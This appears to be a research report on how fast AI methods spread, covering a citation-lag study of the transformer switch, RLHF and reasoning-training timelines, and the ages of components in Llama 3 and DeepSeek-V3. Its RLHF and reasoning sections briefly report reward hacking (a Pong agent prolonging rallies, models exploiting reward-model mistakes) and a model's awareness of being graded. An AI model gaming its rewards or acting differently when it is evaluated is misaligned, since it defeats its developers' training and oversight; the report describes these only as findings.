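All these dates rely on hindsight. Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, tested whether a monitor that processed papers as they came out could have detected the switch from recurrent networks to transformers early. They collected 39,116 preprints on language processing from 2013 to 2022. A keyword filter picked out 23,567 papers about modelling sequences, such as sentences. Another 7,367, on topics that don't depend on the architecture, served as a control.

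The team gave each title and abstract to a small language model, GPT-4o mini. It recorded the paper's type of architecture, whether the method assumed the incumbent design (here, recurrence), whether the paper disputed that design, and whether it reported the design's limitations. The team instructed the model not to use outside knowledge and to support its answers with verbatim quotations. All the language-model processing, including a later study of vision papers, cost less than $11.

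From the answers the team calculated four signals for each quarter: the share of papers relying on the incumbent, the share disputing it, the share reporting its limitations, and a measure of how much the mix of architectures had changed since the previous quarter. They set the detection rule in advance. After a baseline period, a signal counted as detected in the first quarter in which its smoothed value rose above

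baseline mean + 2 × baseline standard deviation

and stayed there for a second quarter.

Over the period, recurrent models fell from 43% of papers in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while transformers rose from 0% to 47%. (Counting papers would thus put the transformer's majority after 2022, at least three years too late for the frontier. Researchers often work with old models: *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports an average age of 3.6 years for the models used in linguistics papers and 4.9 years in computer science.)

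Reliance on recurrence was the only signal that met the rule. It rose from an average of about 20% in the baseline period to about 62% in the first quarter of 2016. Disputes and reported limitations moved in the expected direction but stayed below the threshold, and the measure of change in the mix was too noisy to be useful. No signal crossed the threshold in the control papers.

### Where the 25 quarters come from

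The study's headline result is that this detection came 25 quarters, or just over six years, before a rival method could have registered the transformer. The rival is CD₅, a citation index that researchers use to find papers that displaced earlier work. For a given paper, let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of the works in its reference list, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only those older works. Then

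CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

A score near +1 means later researchers cite the paper instead of its predecessors, and a score near −1 means they cite both. The 5 means that the score counts citations from the five years after publication.

The transformer paper appeared in the second quarter of 2017, so its CD₅ was not available until the second quarter of 2022. This five-year window accounts for 20 of the 25 quarters, and anyone who read the paper on the day it came out was also 20 quarters ahead of CD₅. With a one-year window, the same detection would have led by nine quarters. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues separate the window from the rest of the lead themselves and call the result "an observability lead". Only the five quarters between early 2016 and the paper's publication could count as foresight.

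Even those five are too many, because the rule needs two quarters in a row, so a live monitor could not have confirmed the detection until the end of June 2016, about a year before the paper. GPT-4o mini also did not exist then. The rule can't fire until the baseline period is over. The team tried 108 combinations of settings, and the signal fired in 74% of them, always between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. Those are the first quarters available after their shortest and longest baselines, which ended in 2014 and 2015. The choice of baseline may therefore have influenced the date as much as developments in the field did.

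The study is stronger evidence against citation indices than the 25 quarters are. Even with the full five years of data, CD₅ and two alternative versions of the index stayed close to zero throughout the switch, so waiting longer for this index would not have helped. The formula may explain part of this, because papers that cite only a work's predecessors pull its score towards zero. If 30 later papers cite only the new work, 10 cite both and 960 cite only its predecessors, the score is 20 / 1,000, or 0.02. Leaving out the 960 would give 0.5. But one of the alternatives did leave that term out, and it stayed close to zero too. The 2014 attention paper scored +0.10 and BERT −0.06. The team could not score the transformer paper because the citation database had split its record into fragments.

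### An alarm at the incumbent's high point

The signal, which measured how many papers relied on recurrent networks, crossed the threshold in 2016 because that number had risen sharply. It peaked in the same quarter. A researcher watching at the time would have seen recurrence becoming more popular than ever, and would naturally have decided to study recurrent networks.

The peak came before the fall, as it does for every technique that declines. To estimate how often a sharp rise in reliance on one design leads to its replacement within a few years, we also need cases in which the design stayed in use, such as the transformer. Its share of these papers climbed from zero to 47%, so the same rule would presumably have raised an alarm about transformers within a few years of 2017. Most leading models still use them in 2026, so it would have been a mistake to take that alarm as a sign of imminent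 replacement.

The five quarters are better evidence that recurrent networks had peaked than that a successor was coming, and they give no information about what the successor would be. Agreement on one design could precede a replacement if researchers soon ran into the design's limits and looked for alternatives. But if that had been happening in language research in 2016, disputes and reported limitations should have risen clearly, and they did not reach the study's threshold.

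### Rival signals and human checks

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also compared their signal with six other measures that need no wait for citations, including keyword counts, unusual wording and a model trained to predict CD₅ from text. None of the six detected either switch it was tested on. Their own signal separated papers in the affected area from a control group almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (the chance that a measure ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing). But the comparison favoured their signal, because the team had chosen control papers that contained words such as "attention" but lay outside sequence modelling, so a keyword counter was bound to fail. Reliance on recurrence may also mostly distinguish papers about sequences from papers about other subjects.

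A better argument for classifying methods by whether they rely on recurrence is that this was possible before transformers existed. A search by topic has to wait until the successor has a name. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It finds almost none before 2021, about 128 in 2022 and about 2,101 in 2025, although the paper that set off the rise dates from 2020. Checking for recurrence also catches papers that a keyword search misses, because the word "transformer" appeared in only about a quarter of the papers that had moved away from recurrence.

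To check the language-model labels, two people independently read about 100 abstracts and decided whether each method relied on recurrence, departed from it or fell outside the question. Where both thought the question applied, they agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Kappa fell to 0.55 across all the papers, including those that at least one reader considered outside the question. Their 29 disagreements were reviewed twice. The two reviews agreed on only 16, and the written guidelines settled the rest. The language-model labels matched the final 97 labels 74% of the time overall and 88% of the time where the question applied.

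These checks show that the language models mostly classified abstracts as people would. They don't test whether the signal predicts anything. The training data of a model from the 2020s also includes information about what happened later, and the required quotations limit the influence of that information without removing it.

### The same method applied to vision

The team then ran the procedure on 35,265 vision papers from 2010 to 2019, a period that covers the switch from hand-designed features to convolutional networks. The share of papers using hand-designed features fell from 45% to 1%, and the share using deep convolutional networks rose from 0% to about 79%.

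In vision, the share of papers disputing the incumbent was the first signal to fire, in the first quarter of 2013. That was 19 quarters before CD₅ could have registered AlexNet, but one quarter after AlexNet itself, so it gave no advance warning. The measure of change in the mix fired in early 2014, and the signal for reported limitations fired a quarter later. Most ImageNet teams had already switched by then. The control was also less clean than in language, because two signals eventually crossed the threshold in the control too. The human readers did not check any vision papers.

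The team already knew that both switches had happened, so the study selects on success, as most histories of technology do. The signals that gave warning also differed between the two cases, so a forecaster who had learned from only one would have watched the wrong signal in the other. Reliance on the incumbent gave the only alarm in language, but in vision it declined and gave none. Disputes gave the earliest alarm in vision and none in language.

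## Human feedback and learned reasoning: two training methods compared

Once most language models were transformers, developers made some of their largest gains by changing how the models were trained. Two of these changes, both in post-training, are fairly easy to date. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took about six years to spread from its main paper to most leading models. Training models to reason at length, with rewards that a computer can check, spread in about six months. OpenAI released a model trained this way before any leading developer had published the full method.

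### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system did. An Atari game supplies one in its score, but nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg or a good summary. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by asking people which of two attempts they preferred. Three processes ran side by side:

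1. The system practised its task. A person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to assign rewards that predicted people's choices.
3. The system learned, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to behave in ways that the reward model scored highly.

Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. The reward model can score all of it. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

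The team linked rewards to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the total reward that the model assigns to clip A. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If they are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. A clip that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training minimises the sum of −log P over the choices people made. If the model gave clip A a 73% chance and the person picked A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picked B, it is 1.31. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

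On eight simulated robot tasks, a system trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal in most of them and did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in one, a racing game, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. Human comparisons also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which no reward formula existed. This took 900 comparisons, which were made in less than an hour.

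The experiments also revealed a weakness in collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward without doing what people wanted.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

The basic idea predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues cite 2012 work by Akrour and others as taking the same approach, and Knox and Stone published a related system for learning from human feedback in 2009. The earlier systems handled much simpler problems, such as machines with four degrees of freedom instead of dozens. As with AlexNet, the main contribution of Christiano's team was to make a known idea work with large neural networks.

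OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language models, first to control the style of a text (2019) and then to write summaries (2019 and 2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to almost anything a customer might ask. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, some of them from customers. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking supplied many pairwise comparisons for the reward model, up to 36 for nine answers.

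In the last step the model practised on 31,000 prompts and tried to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before reinforcement learning began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Without it, the model may drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

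OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. On tasks that required answering from a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT was no less biased, though, and plain RLHF made the model worse on several public benchmarks. Mixing in some of the original pre-training reduced these losses but didn't remove all of them.

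The best date for the first frontier use of RLHF is 27 January 2022, Epoch AI's date for InstructGPT. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, followed in November. By the end of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported using RLHF for their main models, so 2023 is a reasonable date for frontier dominance. Nobody kept a count like the one from the translation contest, so the date of dominance could be off by several months.

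| Start date for RLHF | To first frontier use (January 2022) | To frontier dominance (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor: preference learning (2012) | about 10 years | about 11 years |
| Paper: robots and Atari (June 2017) | 4 years 7 months | about 6 years |
| Demonstration on summaries (September 2020) | 1 year 4 months | about 3 years |
| Demonstration on general requests: InstructGPT (January 2022) | 0 | 1 to 2 years |

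The 2017 method for teaching backflips counts here as the one behind ChatGPT because both use the same three processes and the Bradley-Terry formula. The 2017 system learned from scratch and received new comparisons throughout its training, while InstructGPT started from a pre-trained model, and most of its comparisons used answers written before reinforcement learning began. Counting only from work on language models would move the start to 2019 and give about four years instead of six.

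The wait was probably due to the lack of a model as capable as GPT-3. Ranking a model's answers helps only if some of them are already worth preferring, and no language model of 2017 could respond sensibly to a wide range of requests. InstructGPT came 20 months after GPT-3. Computing power doesn't explain the wait, since reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pre-training.

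Safety researchers had the method ready well before then. Christiano's team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, worked on it partly because they worried that AI systems would pursue objectives other than the ones people want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made learned rewards the basis of a research agenda. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, which wanted to test its methods on models that customers were using. Ouyang and colleagues also argued that companies might not adopt a safety technique that made their models less capable, so they worried about the benchmark losses. RLHF probably spread because it made models more useful, and it might have spread much less if it had only made them safer.

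### Rewards that a computer can check

RLHF was designed for tasks without a ready-made reward, while reasoning training goes back to tasks that have one. A computer can check a maths answer against the known solution or run a program's tests, so it can grade millions of attempts without a reward model or human judges.

The most influential public account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from a base model. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, each with a chain of thought followed by a final result. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compared the 16 with one another:

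Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The reward rᵢ depends on whether answer i is correct, and its advantage Aᵢ measures how far that reward is above or below the group's mean, in standard deviations. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so the useful questions are those it solves only some of the time.

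DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in a marked section, but didn't specify how it should reason. Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised its accuracy to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. The model's chains of thought grew from hundreds of words to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

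R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies over those of a reference model on ordinary requests. To make the final R1, DeepSeek started again with several thousand readable examples of reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a broader set of tasks, and then ran reinforcement learning again. The last round combined rewards for answers that could be checked with reward models for helpfulness and safety. It raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6%, but the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

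So R1 needed both methods, but DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. For the same reason, it used no learned reward models for maths and programming.

### A lead time of minus four months

Several techniques used in reasoning training were published before anyone sold a reasoning model. A January 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting showed that models solve more problems when the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps. That same year, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method that trains a model on only the written solutions it produces that reach the right answer. DeepSeek published GRPO in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning.

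OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model of this kind, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but didn't disclose the algorithm, problems or rewards. DeepSeek published its training method on 20 January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. If the leading developers were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, a majority had such a model by March 2025. If OpenAI is counted only from the release of GPT-5 in August, because ChatGPT's default model didn't reason at length before then, the date moves to April, when Alibaba released Qwen3.

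| Start date for reasoning training | To first frontier use (September 2024) | To frontier dominance (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor: chain-of-thought prompting (January 2022) | 2 years 8 months | 3 years 2 months |
| Published precursor: GRPO (February 2024) | 7 months | 1 year 1 month |
| Demonstration: o1-preview (September 2024) | 0 | 6 months |
| Paper: DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | −4 months | 2 months |

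People who relied on papers would have learned how to train a frontier reasoning model four months after they could buy access to one. The paper date is arguably slightly earlier, because Tülu 3, an open recipe from November 2024, already included training on checkable answers, but that was still two months after o1-preview. The true figure is lower than −4 months, since OpenAI must have had the technique working for some time before the release.

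Outsiders can't confirm that o1 and R1 used the same technique. DeepSeek showed only that its own training method gave similar results. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, R1 scores 139.3, between o1-preview (135.2) and the full o1 (142.3).

Even the two months from paper to dominance depended on DeepSeek's decision to publish. If it had waited until June 2025 and its rivals, who were presumably well into their own projects, had still released their models when they did, the lead time would have been −3 months. If no company had published its method, there would be no paper date from which to calculate a lead time.

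Outsiders had six months' warning, counting from the demonstration. Anyone who tried o1-preview could see that it worked on a problem for longer before answering and did better at maths, even without knowing how OpenAI had trained it.

### Why the second method spread faster

The two methods differ most in when they were published relative to their first use in a frontier model. RLHF had been in print for more than four and a half years before that use, while the main account of reasoning training appeared four months after it. After first use, RLHF took one to two years to become dominant and reasoning training took six months, a much smaller difference.

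By 2024 the leading developers already had the software and staff to run reinforcement learning on large language models, because they had used it for RLHF. GRPO simplifies PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. PPO needs an extra network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict future rewards. GRPO replaces that network's predictions with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt, which saves memory and computation.

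Developers also had strong base models. The DeepSeek team concluded that such models already have considerable potential for reasoning, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power. Epoch AI estimates that all the training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 still used about 22% as much computation as pre-training. But bringing out the reasoning didn't require hiring people to rank tens of thousands of answers.

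The benefits of reasoning training were also easier to measure, because it produced large gains on maths and programming benchmarks that every developer already tracked. RLHF's main benefit was that people liked the answers more. Standard benchmarks didn't measure this, and RLHF lowered scores on some of them. Researchers who judged methods by those benchmarks had little reason to adopt RLHF until the public could judge it through ChatGPT. This fits Koch and Peterson's account of vision research, in which shared benchmarks quickly ended doubts about neural networks.

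Competition is another, simpler explanation. Many more companies were trying to build leading language models in 2024 than in 2017. They had far more money and would probably have copied any successful method quickly. With only two cases, we can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of the method's own qualities.

### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its index, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It selected the 17 models that set a new high score and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024. The record score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

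Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but the breakpoint comes five months before o1-preview, and its 90% range, from March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before that release. An unreleased model could not have raised the public record in April. The fitting method may account for some of the mismatch, because a sudden jump can pull the start of a fitted line back to before the jump. Better pre-training and ordinary post-training may also have contributed. The evaluation organisation METR calculates a separate measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which fits o1 much better.

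Comparing two models with the same base is more informative. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on one pre-trained model and gave R1 the reasoning training. V3's time horizon was 18 minutes (margin of error 9 to 34) and R1's was 27 minutes (13 to 51). That is an increase of nearly half, but the margins overlap so much that the true difference could be zero. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, where DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning because checking each attempt took too long. The benefit was far larger on competition maths, for which R1-Zero had trained directly. These results are good evidence that reasoning training improves performance on tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence that it caused the whole field to speed up.

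### Both methods in 2026

Reasoning training is still standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning and can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. It describes this in one short paragraph, so outsiders still know little about OpenAI's training method two years after o1. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) analyzes the models' written reasoning. It also reports how aware Mythos 5 was of being graded during training on coding tasks, which implies that Anthropic uses graded tasks too.

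DeepSeek still uses GRPO but has changed the training step that follows it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company uses GRPO to train separate specialist models for different domains. It then trains a single model to imitate the specialists, using text that the single model writes itself. This step replaces a round of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks.

RLHF has changed more. Human labelling is expensive and slow, so developers have increasingly used AI models to compare answers instead. DeepSeek used its V3 model to judge the 66,000 pairs of answers that trained R1's helpfulness reward model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats the move beyond human-labelled data as one of three main ways RLHF has developed.

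The reward model is changing as well. In the 2017 design, it produces a single number with no explanation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that this number is hard to interpret, and that a model trained against it for too long learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. An alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria. The criteria for a letter of complaint could be that it gives the date of purchase, describes the fault and says what the customer wants. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a language model can assess each criterion separately, and the developer combines the results into one reward. This extends automatic checking to tasks without a single right answer, but the training depends heavily on how good the judging model is.

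DeepSeek-V4 uses rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify and has dropped the conventional reward model. The same model writes and judges the answers, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. DeepSeek reports that this requires very few human annotations. By contrast, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps the name RLHF and the separate reward model but collects no new human judgements. It takes its prompts from a public collection of human comparisons but does not train on the comparisons, and all its rewards come from an existing reward model.

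| System | Who judges the answers | What supplies the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 robots and games | People comparing clips | A reward model that gives one number |
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors ranking answers | A reward model that gives one number |
| DeepSeek-R1, helpfulness (2025) | An earlier DeepSeek model | A reward model that gives one number |
| DeepSeek-V4, hard-to-verify tasks (2026) | The model itself, with rubrics and a few human annotations | The model's own written assessment |
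| *Rufus-Air* (2026) | Nobody new | An existing reward model |

Anthropic still pays crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and attempts to make its models misbehave. But its stated aim in post-training is a model that follows a written constitution, and the card doesn't describe how the workers' preferences are used in training. OpenAI's short account of GPT-6 Astra's training doesn't mention human feedback. OpenAI may have dropped the method, or only left it out of an account that omits nearly all details.

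Whether RLHF is still dominant depends on how narrowly it is defined. Narrowly, it means the 2017 method, in which people compare outputs, a separate network learns from their choices to give each output a score, and reinforcement learning trains the model to raise that score. DeepSeek has stopped doing this, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirms that it still does so for its newest models, so at most two of the three use it. If RLHF means any reinforcement learning that uses a learned model to judge quality, DeepSeek still uses it, so at least one of the three does. Under the narrow definition, RLHF may have lost its majority within about three years, after taking about six to become dominant.

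## The published components of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the proposals left out

Frontier models contain dozens of components that few people outside the field have heard of, unlike convolutional networks, transformers, RLHF and reasoning training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 of them from the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (which shares its base with R1). The catalogue gives each component's publication date, so we can work out how old these techniques were when leading developers used them. But it omits the many more techniques that researchers proposed and nobody adopted.

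### The ages of 36 components

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, picked these models because they were state of the art among open models and their developers had described the training in detail. The catalogue draws on the technical reports for both models and for three predecessors: LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. It includes a technique only if a developer used it, or cited it as the inspiration for something the developer built. Barnett's main question was whether limits on computing power would slow research. (Researchers could have developed about half of the techniques with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2.)

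The ages below are this report's calculations from Barnett's dates. Each age runs from the component's publication to the release of the model that used it. The release dates are 23 July 2024 for Llama 3, when Meta published its technical report and largest version, and 27 December 2024 for DeepSeek-V3. Five components appear in both models and are counted once, using the earlier release date. The median age is 2.3 years. The middle half of the components were between 0.9 and 4.7 years old, and the ages range from 0 to 10.9 years.

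| Kind of component | Number | Median age (years) | Newest | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 2.3 | Multi-head latent attention (0.6) | Transformer (7.1) |
| Training method | 6 | 0.6 | DeepSeek's multi-token prediction (0) | AdamW optimizer (6.7) |
| Cheaper computation | 7 | 2.4 | FP8-LM, training with 8-bit numbers (1.2) | Warp specialization (10.9) |
| Splitting work across chips | 9 | 3.3 | Context parallelism (0.8) | GPipe (5.7) |
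| Data and tokenization | 4 | 5.3 | Finishing on high-quality data (0.2) | Byte-pair encoding (8.9) |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 1.2 | Llama 3's own (0) | Chinchilla (2.3) |

Three years before DeepSeek-V3 came out, 15 of the 36 components had already been published, including four of the eight architectural ones. Ten of the 36 were less than a year old when the model that used them came out.

These figures give each technique's age when the model used it, which can be longer or shorter than the time it takes to become dominant. SwiGLU, a way of calculating a layer's output, was 4.4 years old when Llama 3 was released, but Google had used it in PaLM in April 2022, 2.1 years after the paper. DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, was new, and its age of zero doesn't show when, or whether, most other developers will use it.

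Components that a company invents itself also look young, because it can use them before it publishes them. Barnett notes that DeepSeek developed five of the 17 components listed for DeepSeek-V3, and warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Without those five, the median age for DeepSeek-V3 rises from 2.4 years to 3.2, close to the 3.4 years for Llama 3's 24 components. The catalogue also omits post-training and every closed model, so the median for frontier models could be different.

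### Mixture of experts, and a recent fix for it

The catalogue's entry for mixture of experts is dated January 2024, when DeepSeek published its own version. The idea is much older.

In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same feedforward network, a block of weights that processes tokens one at a time. A mixture of experts has several such blocks, called experts, and a small router that decides which of them each token uses. The output is

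y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where x is the token's representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. If the router sets most of the weights to zero, the computer can skip those experts, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses at any one time. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one more expert processes every token. The model therefore uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5%.

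Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the mixture-of-experts idea in 1991, the year from which Wissner-Gross counts his 20 years for Watson's algorithm. Their experts were small networks for telling vowels apart, and all of them ran on every input. In January 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published the version that developers later adopted, which runs only a few experts on each input. They put it between the layers of a recurrent network because the transformer paper came out five months later. The best demonstration for language models is Google's Switch Transformer of January 2021, which reached the same quality as an ordinary transformer up to seven times faster on the same hardware.

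Most developers still waited to adopt a mixture of experts. Meta kept the ordinary design for Llama 3 in July 2024 because its engineers expected training to be more stable. Less than nine months later, it released Llama 4 with a mixture of experts. By the end of April 2025, four of the seven leading developers counted for reasoning training (Google, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) had main models of this kind.

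| Start date for mixture of experts | To first confirmed use in a main model (Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024) | To frontier dominance (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor (1991) | about 33 years | about 34 years |
| Paper (January 2017) | 7 years 1 month | 8 years 3 months |
| Demonstration: Switch Transformer (January 2021) | 3 years 1 month | 4 years 3 months |

If unconfirmed press reports about GPT-4 are right, a frontier model first used a mixture of experts eleven months earlier, in March 2023. Most large open-weight models released since 2025 use a mixture of experts, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

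Part of the delay was probably because mixture-of-experts helps mainly in very large models. All the experts have to sit in memory even when most are idle, which is less of a burden when a model already needs many chips. The router also tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little.

One of the newest components in the catalogue addresses that second problem. Earlier developers had added a penalty to the training objective whenever the router overused some experts, but the penalty interfered with learning to predict text. In August 2024 DeepSeek researchers published a simpler method, in which the router adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score when choosing among them. After each training step, the bonus rises slightly for experts that received too few tokens and falls for those that received too many. Barnett estimates that the experiments took 2.8 × 10²¹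 operations, less than a thousandth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. The model came out four months after the method was published, so outsiders had little notice of the method, although the mixture-of-experts design it belongs to had been public for almost eight years.

Dating DeepSeek-V3's mixture of experts from 2017 instead of 2024 would change its age from 1.0 years to 7.9. Other entries in the catalogue also build on older work. AdamW is a 2017 correction to the 2014 Adam optimizer, and byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens, began as a data compression method in 1994. The median age of 2.3 years therefore applies to the versions that developers cite, and the underlying ideas are often older.

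### Most modifications don't help

We can't use these ages alone to estimate how often proposals succeed, because they come only from components of successful models. We would also need to count the proposals that failed.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google investigated why developers had adopted so few of the published changes to the transformer. They rebuilt a wide range of these changes in one codebase and compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters. They used the same training text and almost always the same settings, and kept either the parameter count or the amount of computation roughly equal. They tested the models on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

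Only 15 of the 51 variants in the results ended pre-training with a lower loss than the standard transformer's 1.838. (The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.) For seven of the 15, the difference was less than 0.02. Of the other eight, five used closely related gated activation functions, including SwiGLU, and three had a large store of parameters but used only part of it for each token.

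To check for mistakes, Narang's team contacted the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the reimplementation was correct. The team also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on the design's first result, and neither matched the standard transformer. The team concluded that a modification that works in its inventors' code often fails elsewhere.

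The retest was also a fairly good guide to what developers would adopt. Of the three successful groups of ideas, gated activations and mixture of experts became standard parts of large models, but product key memory did not. The Switch Transformer, a version of mixture of experts, had the lowest loss of all, four years before mixtures of experts became dominant. But three ideas are too few to measure how well retesting predicts adoption, and the team was not neutral. Its members included inventors of several of the winners, and Narang and colleagues point out that techniques invented in their codebase did unusually well.

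Only three ideas from the 51 variants also appear in Barnett's catalogue: SwiGLU, mixture of experts (listed there in DeepSeek's version), and RMSNorm, a less compute-intensive way of keeping the numbers inside a network at a stable size. This 6% share is not a reliable estimate of a proposal's chance of success, because the catalogue covers only two models and many of the variants competed for the same place. A model needs only one activation function, for example, and the team tried 11 alternatives.

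Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer proposals and larger models. They compared 19 configurations with a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters, using average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. To measure chance variation, they trained the standard model three times from different random starts and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Six configurations beat the standard model by more than twice that. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62%. Two configurations remained after a correction for this, and one of them failed in all three attempts to train it at 3 billion parameters.

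A strict threshold also excludes changes that work. QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys before the model compares them, missed the corrected threshold at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion it was 1.4 points ahead of the standard model, and both Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 use it. All seven promising changes that completed training at the larger size stayed ahead of the standard model, though their ranking changed. Small tests therefore seem more useful for finding out whether a change helps than for identifying the best one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some changes may help only in models much larger than they could train.

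### Replacements for attention

Researchers have tried for years to replace attention, because its cost grows with the square of the text's length. In a text of 100,000 tokens, each attention layer has to compare about 5 billion pairs. Linear attention, which Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues published in 2020, avoids this by keeping a running summary. In its simplest form, the summary after token t is

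Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

where kₜ and vₜ are the token's key and value. The model reads from the summary with the token's query. Each new token takes the same amount of work, however long the text is. State-space models such as Mamba (2023) also carry forward a summary of fixed size, but use different rules for updating it. The drawback, as with the older recurrent networks, is that a fixed-size summary can't keep every detail of a long text.

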